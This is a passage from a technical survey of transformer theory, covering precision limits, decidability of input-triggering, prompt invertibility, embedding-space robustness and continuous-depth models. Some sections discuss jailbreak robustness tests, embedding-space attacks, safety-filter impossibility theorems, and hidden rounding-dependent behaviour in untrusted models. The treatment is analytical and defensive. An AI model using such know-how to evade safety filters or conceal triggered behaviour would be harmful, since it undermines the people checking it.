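where C depends on the transformer. The influence of any single token therefore fades as the text grows. A transformer whose top token must always lead by some fixed amount will eventually fail on any task where changing one token changes the answer.

How soon that happens depends on C, which can be very large. Attention can give one token a weight of up to about e^s/n, where s is the range of the attention scores. If s is 20, e^s is about 485 million, so attention can still concentrate almost entirely on one token in a context of a million. So the theorem doesn't show that current models become insensitive to single words in long documents. Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent built from finite-precision transformers becomes Turing-complete once it has external memory and simple tools, so a limit on the model alone may not apply to a product that contains it.

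### Even exact real numbers have limited use

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that infinite precision does not, in general, let a transformer compute every function by packing an entire input into one number and looking up the answer. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) had argued along these lines that it could.

Dooley and colleagues bound the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way by varying its weights. To label m inputs in all 2^m ways, the network needs at least 2^m regions in weight space, each giving a different set of labels, so they bound the number of regions. On an input of n tokens, attention computes about n² exponentials, one for each pair of tokens. By a theorem from real geometry, the logarithm of the number of regions grows at most with the square of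 that count. The VC dimension of a transformer of fixed size is therefore at most proportional to n⁴. A look-up table for all strings of n bits would need a VC dimension of 2ⁿ.

The bound rules out some quite simple tasks. A transformer of fixed size can't compute every function that depends only on how often each of six symbols occurs, because the VC dimension of this class grows like n⁵. It also can't read a bit of an input number if the bit's position grows faster than n⁴.

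Infinite precision still gives networks some unrealistic powers. Dooley and colleagues construct a transformer that solves a problem no computer program can solve, by comparing the share of 1s in a string with an uncomputable number stored in the network. Any number format would round that number to a fraction, which would make the comparison easy to program.

It would be natural to assume that a limit on infinitely precise transformers also limits rounded ones, which seem weaker. That doesn't follow. The proof covers networks made from a certain list of operations, including addition, multiplication, division and exponentials, and rounding isn't on the list. A machine that rounds can do things with a few additions that these operations can't do so cheaply. Take

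(x + 2²³) − 2²³.

In real arithmetic, (x + 2²³) − 2²³ equals x. In fp32, it gives the nearest whole number to x for any x from 0 to 2²³, because the fp32 numbers between 2²³ and 2²⁴ are 1 apart. Its graph has over eight million steps. The geometric theorem assumes that the functions have few separate pieces, and two rounded additions violate that assumption. This kind of rounding is also a convenient way to read individual bits.

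Dooley and colleagues reply that developers routinely train models at high precision and then quantise them without catastrophic loss of accuracy, so real transformers can't be exploiting rounding in this way. This is a reasonable argument about how trained models ordinarily behave, but it is an observation separate from the theorem, and it has exceptions. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision, and a rare behaviour that depended on rounding would hardly affect average accuracy. For a model from an untrusted supplier, the real-valued limit needs a separate check, such as testing the behaviour in question in several number formats.

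### Can an algorithm decide whether any input triggers an output?

A safety analyst may want to know whether some input can make a network produce a given output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this problem for transformer encoders that accept or reject texts. Given such an encoder, the problem is to determine whether it accepts at least one text. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

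For the class of encoders they begin with, no such algorithm exists. Three conditions define the class:

- The encoding of position i contains both i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.
- Attention averages over the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, and a small network may process each score first.
- Small networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, combine the results and compute the output.

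Such an encoder can check whether a text describes a correct solution to a certain kind of tiling puzzle. If an algorithm could always decide whether an encoder accepts at least one text, it could also decide whether each such puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do. The result still holds with logarithmic precision, because the number of bits then grows with the length of the text.

The problem becomes decidable once the number format is fixed or the text has a maximum length. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) found the same pattern for state space models, which read text one token at a time and keep their memory in a fixed-size state. The table's last column covers the models in which each number in the state has its own multiplier, which may depend on the token.

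| Restriction | Transformer encoders | State space models (diagonal type) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Fixed number format, periodic position encodings | In NEXPTIME | – |
| Fixed number format, any position encodings | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | – |
| Constant number of bits | – | PSPACE-complete |
| At most n tokens, n in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
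| At most n tokens, n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

(The completeness results for encoders of bounded length apply to classes that include the one described above.)

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXPTIME contains those for which it can check a solution in exponential time. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class. Unary notation writes the limit n as n strokes, while binary needs only about log n digits. A limit of a million takes 20 binary digits, so the same amount of work is far greater relative to the length of the input when the limit is written in binary.

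The benefit of a fixed format is clearest in state space models. If the whole state fits in N bits, there are at most 2^N possible states, so a text with more than 2^N tokens must put the model in the same state twice. Deleting the tokens between the two occurrences doesn't change what the model computes afterward. Therefore, if the model accepts any text, it accepts one with at most about 2^N tokens, and an algorithm can stop searching at that length. With real numbers, the state may never repeat, so this argument gives no length at which to stop. Fixed-format encoders also have a length limit for the search, because the format restricts how many positions attention can distinguish.

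Every deployed language model has a fixed number format and a maximum context length, so Turing-completeness doesn't show that its behaviour on a single input is impossible to verify. The decidability result offers little practical help either, because there are too many cases to check one by one. A state of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits has 2^16,000 possible values, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, and researchers know of none for NP-complete ones.

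Anyone can confirm a triggering prompt by running the model once, but there may be no short proof that no such prompt exists. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network could be much easier to analyse than the hardest in its class. They also do not rule out incomplete methods, such as the fast certifiers for image classifiers.

### Do different prompts always give different states?

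In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, a transformer language model is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different final states. The final state is the last layer's vector at the last token. If injectivity held for deployed models, a company that stored only the final states would in principle be storing its users' prompts.

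The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their final states as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

1. Each operation in the network is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. This holds for matrix multiplication, softmax, the usual form of normalisation and smooth activation functions, but not for ReLU. It follows that h is real-analytic too.
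2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. If their last tokens differ, for instance, one can switch off all the layers' updates so that the final states are just the tokens' own vectors. So h isn't zero everywhere.
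4. Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, which land in a set of measure zero with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, and finitely many such sets together still have no volume.
5. A step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic map of the weights. Except on a set of measure zero, it stretches or bends the space of weights without flattening it, so it can't move a positive volume of starting points into the bad set. Injectivity therefore survives any finite number of steps.

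The argument correctly handles finite training steps and discrete prompts, but it fails when the arithmetic is rounded. A rounded network is a step function rather than a power series, and a step function can be zero over a whole region without being zero everywhere, so step 2 fails. Step 4 fails because the weights a machine can store form a finite set, which has measure zero. A theorem that allows exceptions on a set of measure zero could therefore fail for every storable network. Rounded training also merges different weights that fall in the same rounding cell, which step 5 rules out.

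A simple count shows that injectivity really does fail on a machine. Suppose the final state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. It can take at most

2^(4,096 × 16) = 2^65,536

values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000, or about 2^15.61. There are more prompts than states as soon as the length exceeds

65,536 / 15.61 ≈ 4,198 tokens.

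Some different prompts of about 4,200 tokens must therefore produce exactly the same final state. At twice that length, an average of more than 2^65,000 prompts lead to each state. The argument depends only on the size of the network's state, so it holds however well the network was trained.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about vectors of real numbers. Even a single real number has enough possible values to give every finite prompt a different one. The count also doesn't show which prompts collide. Almost all sequences of 4,200 tokens are gibberish, and the colliding ones may be too. If only 16 continuations were plausible at each position (4 bits per token), the count wouldn't force any two plausible texts shorter than 16,384 tokens to collide.

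The collision tests don't conflict with the count either. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from collections of text and code through several language models and compared the final states of all pairs, about five billion per model. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. We would expect this even if the states carried far less information than their size allows. If prompts fell at random into M different states, the expected number of colliding pairs would be five billion divided by M. Finding none rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of M below about 1.7 billion, or 31 bits. The tests show that ordinary prompts don't routinely collide, but they can't distinguish a state with 100 usable bits from one with 65,536.

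For most practical purposes, the distance between states matters more than whether they coincide. Suppose an auditor has a stored state and wants to identify the prompt by running several candidates on another machine. Let rounding move any state by at most e from its exact value, and let the exact states of the candidates be at least d apart. The stored state then lies within 2e of the auditor's result for the right prompt, and at least d − 2e from the result for any other. The closest match is certain to be the right one if

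d > 4e.

The error in a whole vector can be sizeable. If rounding moves each of 4,096 numbers by 0.01, the vector moves by 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64, and the candidates' states have to be more than 2.56 apart. States 0.1 apart would count as distinct in the collision tests, but the auditor couldn't reliably tell them apart. (If both machines perform exactly the same arithmetic, the auditor can simply look for an identical state.)

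The measure-zero theorem excludes exact coincidences but gives no lower limit for d, so states can be arbitrarily close. The probability of an exact coincidence stays zero for any finite number of prompt pairs, because a finite union of sets with no volume has no volume, but the probability of a near miss can grow with the number of pairs. If each pair has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being too close to separate, five billion pairs will probably contain no such case, but the pairs of all possible 1,000-token prompts will contain a vast number.

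Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the states at every position instead of only the last. Once it knows the earlier tokens, it tries each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the next state. The counting limit doesn't apply, because every new token of about 16 bits comes with a new state of 65,536 bits. The algorithm needs only the states produced by the 50,000 candidates at each position to differ by more than the rounding error, and an analyst can measure that directly. The measurement should use the prompts the claim is about, particularly those that differ in a single digit or name, and the number format the states are stored in.

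## Arguments that treat tokens or layers as a smooth space

Some analyses let a prompt move smoothly through the space of input vectors, and others treat a network's layers as points in continuous time. Both would be approximations even on a computer with perfect arithmetic, because tokens and layers are discrete.

### The points that text can reach

Suppose that a vocabulary has V tokens and that the look-up table holds a vector of d numbers for each. A prompt of k tokens becomes k of these vectors, which together form a single point in a space of k × d dimensions. Prompts of at most n tokens therefore reach at most

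V + V² + … + Vⁿ

points. That number is enormous but finite. The points also keep a minimum distance from one another. Two different prompts of the same length differ in at least one token, so they are at least as far apart as the two closest vectors in the table. Unless two tokens share a vector, every prompt sits in a ball that contains no other prompt of its length. Prompts of different lengths don't even lie in the same space.

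Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, studied what models do between these points. They gave each token a "duration", which multiplies its weight in attention and equals 1 in ordinary use. In one test, Llama 3 had to count the word "apple" in a sentence that contained it four times. As the researchers reduced the duration of those four words, the model's preferred answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. On 200 such tasks, they saw on average 190% more distinct answers than they would expect from models that treat words as indivisible. Vectors between two tokens also had meanings different from those of both tokens. The network's function evidently extends in an orderly way beyond the inputs used in training, which helps to explain why gradients and interpolation are useful for studying it, although users cannot type these intermediate inputs.

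### Guarantees carry over to text, failures may not

Let R be a region of embedding space and T the set of points that prompts can reach. Then:

- If a property holds at every point of R, it holds at every prompt in R.
- If the property fails somewhere in R, it may still hold at every prompt in R.

A proof about a whole region of embedding space also covers the token vectors inside it, so it applies to text if it allows for rounding. A failure at a point between token vectors doesn't show that the model fails on text until someone finds a text that produces it.

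However, the guarantee may cover very little text. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares a certified radius with the distances between word vectors. In its example, each coordinate can move by up to 0.0001, well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 would reach only the closest pairs of synonyms. The paper warns that these comparisons give a sense of scale and do not certify anything against token changes.

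An analyst can check this without running the model, by computing the distance from each prompt token's vector to the nearest other vector in the table, using the same distance measure as the certificate. If all of these distances exceed the radius, the certificate covers no text other than the original prompt.

A ball around a prompt also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't cover an inserted word. Even a typing error can fall outside it, because deleting a letter often splits a word into several tokens. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that such edits land far from the region used in its training, while a change of case usually stays close. To address this, it added single-character variants of each sentence to the training data. Since the list of variants is finite, a developer can also test them one by one.

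In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) computed bounds on the distance from a text to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. A proof that the answer stays the same throughout a region around the text gives a lower bound, and a word substitution that changes the answer gives an upper bound. If the bounds are 0.2 and 0.9, for example, no substitution within 0.2 changes the answer, but those further away need individual tests.

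A common way to turn harmful vectors that lie between tokens into text is to replace each one with the nearest token. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), perturbations changed the model's internal representations substantially, but the nearest tokens stayed the same, so the recovered text was the original text. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studied vectors trained to make a model perform a task. It found vectors that performed within 2% of the best ones even though their nearest tokens spelled out an arbitrary text, such as the description of a contradictory task. The nearest text is therefore a poor guide to what a vector does, and the analyst has to run the text itself. The exception is a system that accepts vectors as input or feeds its own averaged vectors back, as Soft Thinking does, because vectors between tokens occur in that system.

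### How well embedding-space tests predict tests with text

A failure between tokens might still be a useful warning sign. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, 2025) tested this on 33 open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, using 300 harmful requests. For comparison, they ran six automated methods that search for damaging prompts in ordinary text. These methods tried 727 prompts per request, and the researchers counted a failure if any prompt made the model comply.

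They compared the resulting failure rates with those from three tests that need less compute: searching in embedding space, supplying the first words of the model's answer, and sending the request unmodified. The embedding-space search took about 5 seconds per request, against 1,731 seconds for the six text methods.

Across model families, the ranking from unmodified requests matched the reference most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two tests had correlations of 0.90 and 0.79. The paper doesn't specify which figure belongs to which test, but it concludes that supplying the first words generally did worst, so 0.90 is presumably for the embedding-space search. That search gave a better linear fit than unmodified requests, and it ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests.

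A correlation of 0.90 is good enough to help a developer choose between models or training checkpoints. But the developer can't use it to convert a failure rate in embedding space into one for text, or to predict which requests would fail. It also doesn't show that embedding space holds special information about robustness, since sending the plain request ranked the models at least as well. The correlation may exist because some models are more cautious on every test.

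Training on continuous perturbations can also improve behaviour on text. Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reports substantial gains against text-based tests in five models. The guarantee for regions can't explain these gains, because the perturbed regions need not contain the test texts. The improvement is an observed generalisation, and it is incomplete. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training in a ball around the original request does not handle paraphrases, so it places the ball around reworded requests.

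### A theorem about continuous filters

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, use continuity to reach a far more general conclusion. They consider a filter that rewrites prompts before a model reads them, and prove that no continuous filter which leaves safe prompts unchanged can make every output safe. The theorem has three hypotheses:

- The prompts form a connected space X, which means that X doesn't divide into two separate open parts. (X must also be Hausdorff, a condition that every space with distances meets.)
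- A continuous function f scores how unsafe the model's output is for each prompt. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, and X contains scores on both sides of τ.
- The filter D is a continuous map from X to X, and D(x) = x for every safe x.

The conclusion is that some prompt z has a score of exactly τ and passes through the filter unchanged. The argument runs as follows.

1. The points that D leaves unchanged form a closed set. If a series of unchanged points approaches a limit, continuity forces D to leave the limit unchanged too.
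2. The safe region is open, because a score below τ stays below τ when the prompt moves slightly.
3. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither, so it isn't closed, and some point z outside it is a limit of safe points.
4. By continuity, the score of z is at most τ. Since z isn't safe, its score is exactly τ, and by step 1, D leaves z unchanged.

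For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. A continuous filter that leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory with the proof assistant Lean, which guards against errors in the deduction but not against hypotheses that don't fit a language model. Token sequences form a set of separate points, not a connected space. Every subset is therefore both open and closed, so step 3 produces no z. Every function on such a set is also continuous, so requiring continuity rules nothing out. A filter that replaces each unsafe prompt with one fixed harmless prompt then meets every requirement the theorem places on a filter. Bhatt and colleagues give a two-prompt version of this filter to show that their theorem needs connectedness. The difficulty in building the full version is recognising the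 unsafe prompts, which the theorem doesn't address.

The paper tries to connect its theorem to text through Tietze's extension theorem, which extends the scores on any finite set of prompts to a continuous score on a connected space. The paper's result does hold for every such extension, but the point z may lie between token vectors, where the scores come from the extension and not from any text.

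Tietze's theorem also supports the opposite conclusion. A filter defined only on actual prompts can leave the safe ones unchanged and send the unsafe ones to a harmless prompt x₀. By Tietze's theorem, it extends to a continuous filter on the whole space that treats every actual prompt the same way. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this extended filter, because the filter may move safe points that correspond to no text a user could enter.

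A limit on how steep the filter can be is a more realistic constraint. Suppose that a safe prompt lies 0.1 from an unsafe one and 5 from x₀. The filter has to send two points that are 0.1 apart to points 5 apart, so it must magnify distances at least 50 times. Bhatt and colleagues prove further results of this quantitative kind. If scores change by at most L per unit of distance and the filter magnifies distances by at most K, then

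f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L K × (distance from x to z).

The filter can't push scores near z far below the threshold. The paper also shows that if f rises steeply enough near z, a region of positive volume stays unsafe, though even that region may contain no text.

The definition of "safe" also matters. In the numerical example, the filter that replaces every score above 0.5 with 0.5 is continuous and never lets a score exceed 0.5. It fails only because a score of exactly 0.5 doesn't count as safe. Bhatt and colleagues accept that their result is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign.

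Their separate theorem for finite sets does apply to tokens. It assumes injectivity instead of continuity, which here means that the filter never sends two different prompts to the same prompt. An injective filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe. If it sent an unsafe prompt to a safe prompt s, it wouldn't be injective, because it also sends s to itself.

The proof is valid, but a safety filter doesn't need to be injective. It can work by replacing many harmful prompts with the same harmless one. Bhatt and colleagues point out that such a filter destroys evidence. The model's input no longer shows whether the original prompt was harmful, so any logging or detection has to happen before the filter.

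Their experiments illustrate the difference between continuous and discrete filters. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompt types and filled 82 cells, 66 of them unsafe. Filters that could jump up to one, three, five or eight cells left 55, 29, 3 and 0 cells unsafe, respectively. These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers only continuous filters, but a filter on tokens can jump too. Among the filters that moved prompts, only one met the theorem's steepness condition. It moved them along lines of nearly equal score, so it would have removed little danger anyway.

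### Do token vectors lie on a smooth surface?

The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth surface of far fewer dimensions. A manifold looks flat at close range, as the Earth does to someone standing on it, and a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. If token vectors formed such a surface, analysts could measure distances along it and use calculus on it.

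*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether token embeddings lie on a manifold by counting the tokens within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension k, the count grows like r^k, so doubling r multiplies it by four in two dimensions and by eight in three. A plot of log count against log r is therefore a straight line with slope k, and a significant change of slope at some distance is evidence against a manifold.

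They also tested a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which can have a different dimension at small and large scales. A narrow strip, for instance, looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the distance grows but can't rise.

Robinson and colleagues ran the tests around every token of four models, at a significance level of 0.001. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their published figures, show how many rejections to expect by chance if the p-values are uncorrected and how many tokens would survive a Bonferroni correction. The correction divides a significance level of 0.05 by the number of tokens tested.

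| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Manifold rejections expected by chance | Manifold rejections after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 | 2 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 | 3 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

The paper states that its p-values account for multiple testing. The 195 manifold rejections stand if each individual value includes that correction. Otherwise, chance alone could explain most of them, and only GPT2's total would be clearly higher than expected. Each model would still have at least one token that chance is unlikely to explain, but the results would no longer support the claim that irregular tokens are common.

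Robinson and colleagues also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much between tokens for them to lie on a single manifold. In GPT2, at short range, a quarter of the estimates are 20 or less and half are 389 or more. The high estimates deserve some caution because they rest on a very narrow range of distances. At dimension 389, increasing the distance by only 2.8% would raise the number of tokens within it from one to the entire vocabulary. In Llemma7B, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile are all 4,096, exactly the length of its vectors, which looks like an upper limit of the method.

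No finite set of points can rule out every manifold, because a smooth curve can always be drawn through them if it may bend sharply enough. The test can reject only the narrower hypothesis that the tokens are a fairly even sample from a surface with limited curvature. The curvature limit is expressed as the surface's reach, which is roughly how far one can move off the surface before the nearest point on it stops being unique. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting graphs for a sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a highly curved manifold could still fit. A change of slope might also come from tokens crowding together on a smooth surface.

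They predict that prompts containing the flagged tokens will produce less stable answers, and they prove that irregularities can carry through to the output of a typical transformer under certain conditions. But they did not measure the stability of any answers, so the prediction remains untested.

### Local structure and curved activations

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) responds to these findings by replacing the single global manifold with a weaker assumption, that a smooth surface approximates the token vectors within each sufficiently small neighbourhood of meaning. According to the paper, this is enough for purposes such as estimating dimension and approximating the surface locally by a flat one. But in a finite vocabulary, a small enough neighbourhood contains only one token, so the assumption is trivially true. To make it testable, an analyst has to state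 the neighbourhood's size, the surface's dimension and the largest acceptable error.

Activations deeper in a network are different objects from the token table, and curved surfaces sometimes describe them well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model decides where to break lines in text. The model has to count characters, and the activations that represent the count follow a curve. Many attention heads contribute to its curvature because no single component can produce enough variation. The paper also describes the same computation using separate features, and finds that the geometric description makes some steps clearer, such as how the model detects that the line is about to end.

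Character counts are whole numbers, so the model's representations of them only have to lie close to this curve and in order. Nothing has to correspond to a count of 41.5. The paper suggests the result may be so clean because line-breaking is a natural task that even tiny models can do, and less practised behaviour may not have such neat geometry.

How much smoothness an analysis needs depends on its use.

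| Use | What it needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a quantity from activations | A curve that passes close to them | The error on activations outside the fitted set |
| Estimating local dimension | A steady slope over a range of distances | Whether the estimate depends on the range |
| Measuring distance along the surface | A connected surface with limited curvature | Gaps, isolated tokens and sharp bends |
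| Arguing that a path must cross a boundary | Connected inputs | Fails for text, which jumps between points |

### Layers as steps in time

In residual networks, such as transformers, each layer adds an update to its input. In a network of N layers with updates of size 1/N, layer n computes

x_(n+1) = x_n + (1/N) f(x_n, θ_n),

where θ_n stands for that layer's weights. This has the same form as Euler's method, which solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE) in small steps. The corresponding smooth path satisfies

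dx/ds = φ(x, s), from s = 0 to s = 1,

where φ agrees with f at each layer and fills in the depths between them. A neural ODE is a network defined by such an equation.

In the continuous version, if φ is well-behaved, two paths that start at different points never meet, so one can in principle trace any output back to a single input. A residual network can violate this because a finite step can carry one path across another.

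Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bound the distance between the network and the smooth path by

(e^L − 1) / (2L) × C_N / N.

L limits how fast φ changes with x, and C_N is the largest rate at which the velocity changes along the path. With L = 1, C_N = 1 and 32 layers, the gap is at most 0.027. But if consecutive layers have unrelated weights, φ has to change completely within a depth of 1/N. C_N then grows in proportion to N, so adding layers doesn't reduce the bound. With L = 1 and C_N = N, the bound is 0.86 for any number of layers.

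The gap between a network and its smooth version can persist however many layers the network has. Suppose the weights θ alternate between 1 and −1 across N layers, and f(x, θ) = θ². Each layer adds 1/N to x, so the network moves x by 1 in total. If the smooth version interpolates linearly between the weights, θ repeatedly passes through zero, so θ² averages 1/3 and x moves by only 1/3.

Sander and colleagues also prove a positive result for networks in which f is linear in x. If neighbouring layers start with similar weights and the initial loss is small enough, the weights stay similar throughout training and the gap shrinks like 1/N. By contrast, an ordinary image classifier did not behave like an ODE. Training ResNet-101 on ImageNet failed when they tried to recover its activations by running the layers approximately backwards, as one could with an ODE.

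Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, provide a practical test. They trained neural ODEs with a fixed step size and then ran them with smaller steps. If a network follows a differential equation, smaller steps should give a more accurate solution and the same predictions. Networks trained with small steps passed this test, but those trained with large steps lost accuracy sharply because their weights had adapted to the step size used in training.

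For each dataset, they found a critical step size below which the continuous description held. Accuracy at the training step size showed no clear dependence on that size, so it didn't reveal when the steps were too large. To address this, they periodically tested the network with a more accurate solver during training and shortened the steps if accuracy dropped.

### Continuous depth in transformers

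The usual transformer doesn't scale each layer's update by 1/N, where N is the number of layers. *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) writes each layer as an Euler step of size 1. Any layer can be written this way, so the formula alone doesn't show that the layers approximate a smooth path. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an ODE for language models by letting the number of layers go to infinity and assuming that each update shrinks in proportion. Its conclusions hold for a given model only if that model's updates are small and vary smoothly with depth.

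The form of the limit depends on how the updates shrink and how the weights are related across layers. According to *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026), updates of size 1/N lead to an ODE, while updates of size 1/√N with independent random weights lead to a stochastic differential equation, whose paths include random noise. Independent updates partly cancel, so they must be larger to have a lasting effect. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes weights that vary smoothly across layers and weights that are independent as two ends of a range.

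Independent weights can also lead to an ODE if many of them average out. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) derives such a "mean ODE", whose velocity is an average over a distribution of weights, and explains how to adapt it to transformers. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) studies limits of this kind for the optimiser behind most large language models. It cites an error rate for earlier models of

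1/N + 1/√(N H),

up to a constant, where H measures the width of the layers. These theorems describe families of ever larger networks, and the constant decides how good the approximation is for any one of them.

*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) separates two claims. If the weights approach a fixed smooth function of depth as layers are added, the networks converge to one common flow. Without that assumption, each network still stays close to its own ODE, whose weights are constant within each layer and jump at the next. In the example with alternating weights, this ODE gives the exact answer because θ² is always 1. But this ODE changes with the number of layers, so an analyst can't use it to predict what a deeper network would do.

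Measurements on trained transformers give some support to treating layers as continuous. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found strong continuity in activations from one layer to the next. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that a linear map almost perfectly relates neighbouring layers' activations, and that removing many layers causes little loss.

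However, consecutive layers can have similar activations without computing similar updates. If each update is a tenth as long as the running total and points in an unrelated direction, consecutive activations still have a cosine similarity of 0.995, because most of the vector carries over unchanged. An ODE approximation requires the updates themselves to vary smoothly with depth.

One can adapt Ott and colleagues' test to check this. If F_n(x) is the update that layer n adds, the adapted test replaces each layer with two half-steps, the first adding ½F_n and the second adding half the average of F_n and F_(n+1). If the final scores change by less than the decision margin, the continuous description is adequate for that decision. Averaging the updates is safer than averaging the weights because the order of neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 7 in one layer need not correspond to neuron 7 in the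 next.

Developers can also build smoothness in. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) found that using a more accurate solver and gradually refining the layers produced weights that varied smoothly with depth, while training with Euler steps produced much rougher weights. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) makes the weights a function of continuous depth and reports performance comparable with GPT models. *OT-Transformer* (2025) tested a transformer trained with 20 time steps to recognise handwritten digits. Without the paper's added regularisation, accuracy was 18.2% with one step, 85.1% with four, 96.3% with eight and 96.8% with all 20. This levelling-off suggests that 20 steps were enough to approximate a smooth path, though runs with more than 20 would test this more directly.

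## Deciding whether gradient flow describes a training run

Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to gradient flow, with the learning rate η as the step size. Developers usually choose η for speed, so a claim about a training run that relies on gradient flow needs evidence that η was small enough for gradient descent to follow the flow closely.

### One step on a quadratic loss

For the loss L(w) = ½cw², where c is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 1 − 0.1c. Gradient flow multiplies w by e^(−0.1c) over the same training time.

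| Curvature c | ηc | Descent | Flow | What descent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.905 | Follows the flow closely |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.607 | Approaches the minimum faster |
| 15 | 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.223 | Jumps across the minimum at every step |
| 20 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 0.135 | Bounces at a constant distance |
| 21 | 2.1 | −1.10 | 0.122 | Diverges |

Only the product ηc matters. Once it exceeds 1, w changes sign at every step, and no flow that depends only on w can do that, because it would have to pass through w = 0, where it stops. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, show where the usual repair fails. The flow that passes exactly through the points of descent has a rate per step of

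ln(1 − ηc) = −ηc − (ηc)²/2 − (ηc)³/3 − …,

and this series converges only for ηc below 1. Theorists often keep the first two terms. At c = 5 the second term helps, giving 0.535 where descent gives 0.50. At c = 15 it gives 0.072, which is further from the true size of 0.5 than plain gradient flow is.

The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction and is called the sharpness, S. Gradient descent can follow gradient flow in thousands of gently curved directions while it oscillates in the sharpest one.

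### When descent provably follows the flow

Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a condition under which every step of descent stays within a distance ε of the flow up to a training time T. Suppose that both start from the same weights, and consider all points within ε of the flow's path. Let β be an upper limit on the size of the curvature at those points and γ an upper limit on the length of the gradient. Let m(t) be at least minus the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian near the flow's position at time t, so that m is positive where the loss curves downwards. The condition is that, for every t up to T,

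η < ε / (βγ G(t)), where G(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(r) dr) ds.

Gradient descent uses a slightly outdated gradient between steps, which adds error at a rate of at most βγη. The factor G(t) describes how that error then shrinks where the loss is convex and grows exponentially where the loss curves downwards.

A simpler version of the condition uses a single β and a single m for the whole space and requires a loss L that is never negative. It takes one of three forms, where L₀ is the starting loss and q = 1 / (√(2β³L₀) + β²ε). The examples below use β = 10, L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and T = 10.

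| Smallest curvature anywhere | Condition | Largest η in the example |
|---|---|---|
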